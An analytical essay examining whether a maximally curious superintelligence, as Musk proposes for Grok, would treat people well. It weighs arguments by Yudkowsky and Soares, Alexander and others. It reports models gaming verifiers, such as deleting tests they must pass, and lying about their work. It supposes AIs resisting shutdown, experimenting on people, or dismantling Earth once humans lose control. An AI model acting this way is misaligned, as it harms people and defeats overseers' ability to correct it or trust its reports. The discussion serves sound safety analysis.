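Even if the AI needs people, they could be miserable, as farm animals often are. Farmers keep chickens because nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that being needed in this way has not been good for chickens. Factory farms keep them in whatever conditions yield the most eggs for the least money, and breeders have produced meat birds with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Conditions improve when somebody with influence cares about the chickens as well as the eggs. Cattle farmers decide which of their animals may mate, because breeding affects profits. If synthetic meat becomes cheap enough, there will be far fewer cows.

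The comparison with caged hens is less convincing for curiosity than for symmetry. Hens still lay good eggs in cages, but studying caged people would reveal little about how free people live. A curious AI would therefore have a reason to give some people freedom, since it would have to leave them alone to learn what they do when nobody interferes. Field biologists try not to disturb the apes they watch for the same reason.

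It would also want to know what people do in other conditions. Alexander suggested that it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Half is in fact the efficient choice. If n₁ people live in one condition and n₂ in the other, and outcomes vary equally in both, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₂

For a fixed total number of people, the variance of the estimate is smallest when the groups are equal in size. Putting only 1% of people in the miserable group would make the variance about 25 times as large. With eight billion people, either estimate would be extremely precise, so a sensible scientist would accept the smaller group or refuse to run the experiment. An AI that maximised what it learned would accept the smaller group only if it could learn more by using the other people for something else.

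Happy people may also stop being informative. Alexander mentions that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

Musk compares people living alongside a superintelligence to chimpanzees living alongside people. When Patel remarked that people don't help chimpanzees spread, Musk answered that people could have exterminated them but chose to give them protected areas. He told Isaacson that a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about ruling people, just as nobody tries to manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in a reserve.

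But chimpanzees have also suffered because scientists found them interesting. American laboratories infected them with hepatitis for decades, since hardly any other animal could catch the human viruses. Most of that research ended after people who cared about chimpanzees objected to it. Reserves were likewise founded by people who cared about the animals, rather than to maximise how much anyone could learn from them.

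The chimpanzee comparison requires people to be interesting enough for the AI to protect them, but not so interesting that it interferes. Musk doesn't always think that advanced minds would find us interesting. According to a Chinese report, he guessed in a December 2026 interview for the *God Coded* podcast that aliens might have taken one look at us and moved on, as people in a boat might pass an island of chimpanzees with whom they had nothing to talk about. He was only speculating about why nobody has met any aliens, but a civilisation that can cross interstellar space is presumably curious, and the one he imagined doesn't stay to observe us.

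Freedom is the hardest of the three to get from curiosity. Free people can refuse to take part in a study, build a rival AI or try to switch the curious one off, which would stop it from learning anything more. Musk accepts that people won't control a superintelligence. He told Patel it would be foolish to assume they could if there were a million times more machine intelligence than human intelligence. People could lose control of an AI and still keep a good deal of personal freedom, but the AI would decide how much they kept.

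### Data that nobody can replace

Musk's defenders have a better argument than the comparison with rocks. An AI that destroyed humanity could never find out what people would have done next, whereas it could still study the rocks in a million years. A curious AI therefore has a reason to be cautious even if it doubts that people are worth much.

Suppose it could gain 100 units of knowledge by taking Earth apart now, or 99 by waiting a century first. It thinks there is a 10% chance that by then it will have discovered something about people that makes keeping them worth 1,000 units. The expected value of waiting is

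0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 189.1

so it waits. Economists call the extra 89.1 units option value. The same reasoning would protect coral reefs and old libraries, and it is probably the best reason to expect a curious AI not to kill everyone on its first day. But in nine cases out of ten, this AI takes Earth apart when the century ends. The argument supports delay, and delay becomes less valuable as the AI learns more about people.

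Schmidhuber, who has thought about curious machines for longer than almost anyone, includes a similar limit in his predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares say he believes that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love people because people are so good at simplifying things. In interviews he has been more guarded, predicting that intelligent machines will be fascinated by life at least until they fully understand it, and also that they will mostly be interested in each other. Neither prediction gives people much to rely on once the machines have understood them.

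The AI might also copy the data. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and run mostly crude simulations of them. Whether this would benefit the AI depends on how good the simulations are. If they are poor, living people remain the better source of information, and Musk's argument has some force. A more capable AI would presumably make better simulations and have less use for living people, so they would be less safe with it. A simulation good enough to replace a person might also be able to suffer, and an AI that was only curious would have no reason to prevent that.

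It seems that no simulation can predict what people will really do, because small accidents change history. This gives an AI a reason to keep people around only if it wants to know the actual course of events and not just how people work in general. Such an AI would value a record of the weather on Jupiter just as much.

### Curiosity with some kindness added

Musk may not be relying on curiosity alone. In Cockatoo's transcript of his July 2026 interview for The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he says that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity", but also that its makers should ensure it cares about people and wants them to be happy. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness. Perhaps he sees these as extra safeguards, which would be sensible. They are also goals separate from curiosity, and both are about people.

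Adding even a little concern for people could make a large difference, because sparing them may eventually take very little of an AI's resources. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people's sake would easily give up the billionth that Earth's sunlight makes up. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think an AI will look after people only if it has some concern for them.

Much would depend on what the AI cared about. An AI that cared slightly about the survival of the human species could satisfy that concern by keeping a small population in captivity. One that cared slightly about each person's happiness might still sacrifice some people in an experiment if it learned enough from it. A curious AI with the right sort of concern for people could be a good thing to have, and its curiosity would probably make it more useful to them. But it would look after people because its designers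 had told it to care about them, so its human values would not have come from its curiosity.

### Whether every clever mind is curious

Some people hope that nobody will need to design any of this. They argue that an agent without curiosity would miss things it needed to know, so any sufficiently intelligent machine must come to love discovery and variety as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that an agent can do the useful part of curiosity's work by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do by its existing goals if it finds something out:

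value of information = expected result of the best choice after finding out − expected result of the best choice now

Their example is an odd-looking patch of dirt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it hides treasure worth £1,000, and digging costs £20. Digging without more information loses £10 on average, so it is better to walk past and gain nothing. A metal detector that never makes mistakes would let the agent dig only when the treasure is there, which is worth 1% of £980, or £9.80. Even an agent with no curiosity will therefore pay up to £9.80 to use the detector.

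Ranking observations by information gain is different from ranking them by usefulness. The detector's answer carries only about 0.08 bits, while watching a stranger toss a coin yields one bit but is useless to someone with no bet on it. Human curiosity seems to fall somewhere between information gain and usefulness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people were content for a very long time with the explanation that Thor throws lightning bolts, and that students are often bored by the mathematical explanation, which is far more useful.

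Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can learn from experience which kinds of idle exploration tend to be useful, and set aside time for them. This is their reply to the possible objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they haven't imagined. The reply seems right, and it means that a machine with quite different goals could run laboratories and send out probes without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

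Variety raises the same issue. An agent that never tried anything new would miss better options, and one that always tried something new would never benefit from what it had found. Decision theorists call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. Imagine a long row of levers, each of which always pays the same amount. That amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the player has to pull a lever once to discover it. If the player has N pulls and tries k levers before sticking with the best of them, the expected total is

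k/2 + (N − k) × k/(k + 1)

The first term is the average payment while exploring, and k/(k + 1) is the average payment from the best of k levers. The total is highest when k is about √(2(N + 1)) − 1.

| Pulls available | Levers to try first | Share of pulls spent exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% |

A player with more time has reason to try more levers, but trying them takes up a smaller share of that time. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe without repeating any. Then it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever, which would not be a mistake by its own standards.

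Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* that human boredom differs from this sort of exploration. People tire even of their favourite things, and they want variety in a good life whether or not it helps them find something better. An efficient agent need not share that wish.

An agent that maximised information gain would pull each lever only once, because it would then know everything about that lever, so it would not end up with the cheesecake. A designer can therefore build a machine that wants to keep looking for new things, but can't count on that desire to come with intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a language model might acquire a taste for discovery during training, much as people did through evolution.

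They also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation. This is harder to reconcile with another of their examples, in which an AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to start valuing happiness because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to stop valuing it. An AI would replace its curiosity drive only if the drive were a habit that got in the way of its other goals.

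### What Grok is trained to do

If curiosity doesn't come with intelligence, someone has to train it in. Alexander doubts that anyone knows how. Engineers can reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious, and after many rounds it may explore ruins in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. But many goals would produce that behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it was powerful enough, the easiest way to do that would be to empty the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, in which case it could ban people from having children because new people would complicate matters.

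Alexander acknowledges that this objection applies to any goal that engineers try to teach by reward. He thinks curiosity is a worse choice than most because the company couldn't take it back. If an AI follows its owner's orders, the owner can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. An AI trained only to be curious would have no reason to stop. The drawback of an obedient AI is that somebody has to give the orders, and Alexander credits Musk with not wanting to be a dictator. But he points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and would do so once, with no way to change it later.

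Another reason Musk avoided explicit morality was his fear that teaching an AI to be good also teaches it how to be the exact opposite. People online call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of a video-game character. Alexander found little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and he had never seen that training turn it into a Nazi. If the effect were real, he argued, it would also threaten Musk's plan, by producing an AI that preferred moon rocks to cities.

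In practice, xAI trains Grok much as other companies train their models. Grok first learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had extended this training from mainly mathematics and coding to many other fields. Patel told Musk that a model can learn to cheat such checks, for example by deleting the test it is supposed to pass. Musk said that reality is "the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up whatever the AI says about it. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk agreed that people should want more from an AI than correct physics, and said xAI was working on tools to trace a model's errors and deceptions to their source.

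Grok's treatment of its users is hardly evidence about how a maximally curious AI would treat them, because a reward for solving a set problem isn't a reward for curiosity. No company is known to have released a model with curiosity as its only objective, and it is hard to see who would buy one. Alexander wondered how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. The closest examples are research agents such as those Burda and colleagues trained on video games with prediction error as the only reward, and those agents had no people to look after.
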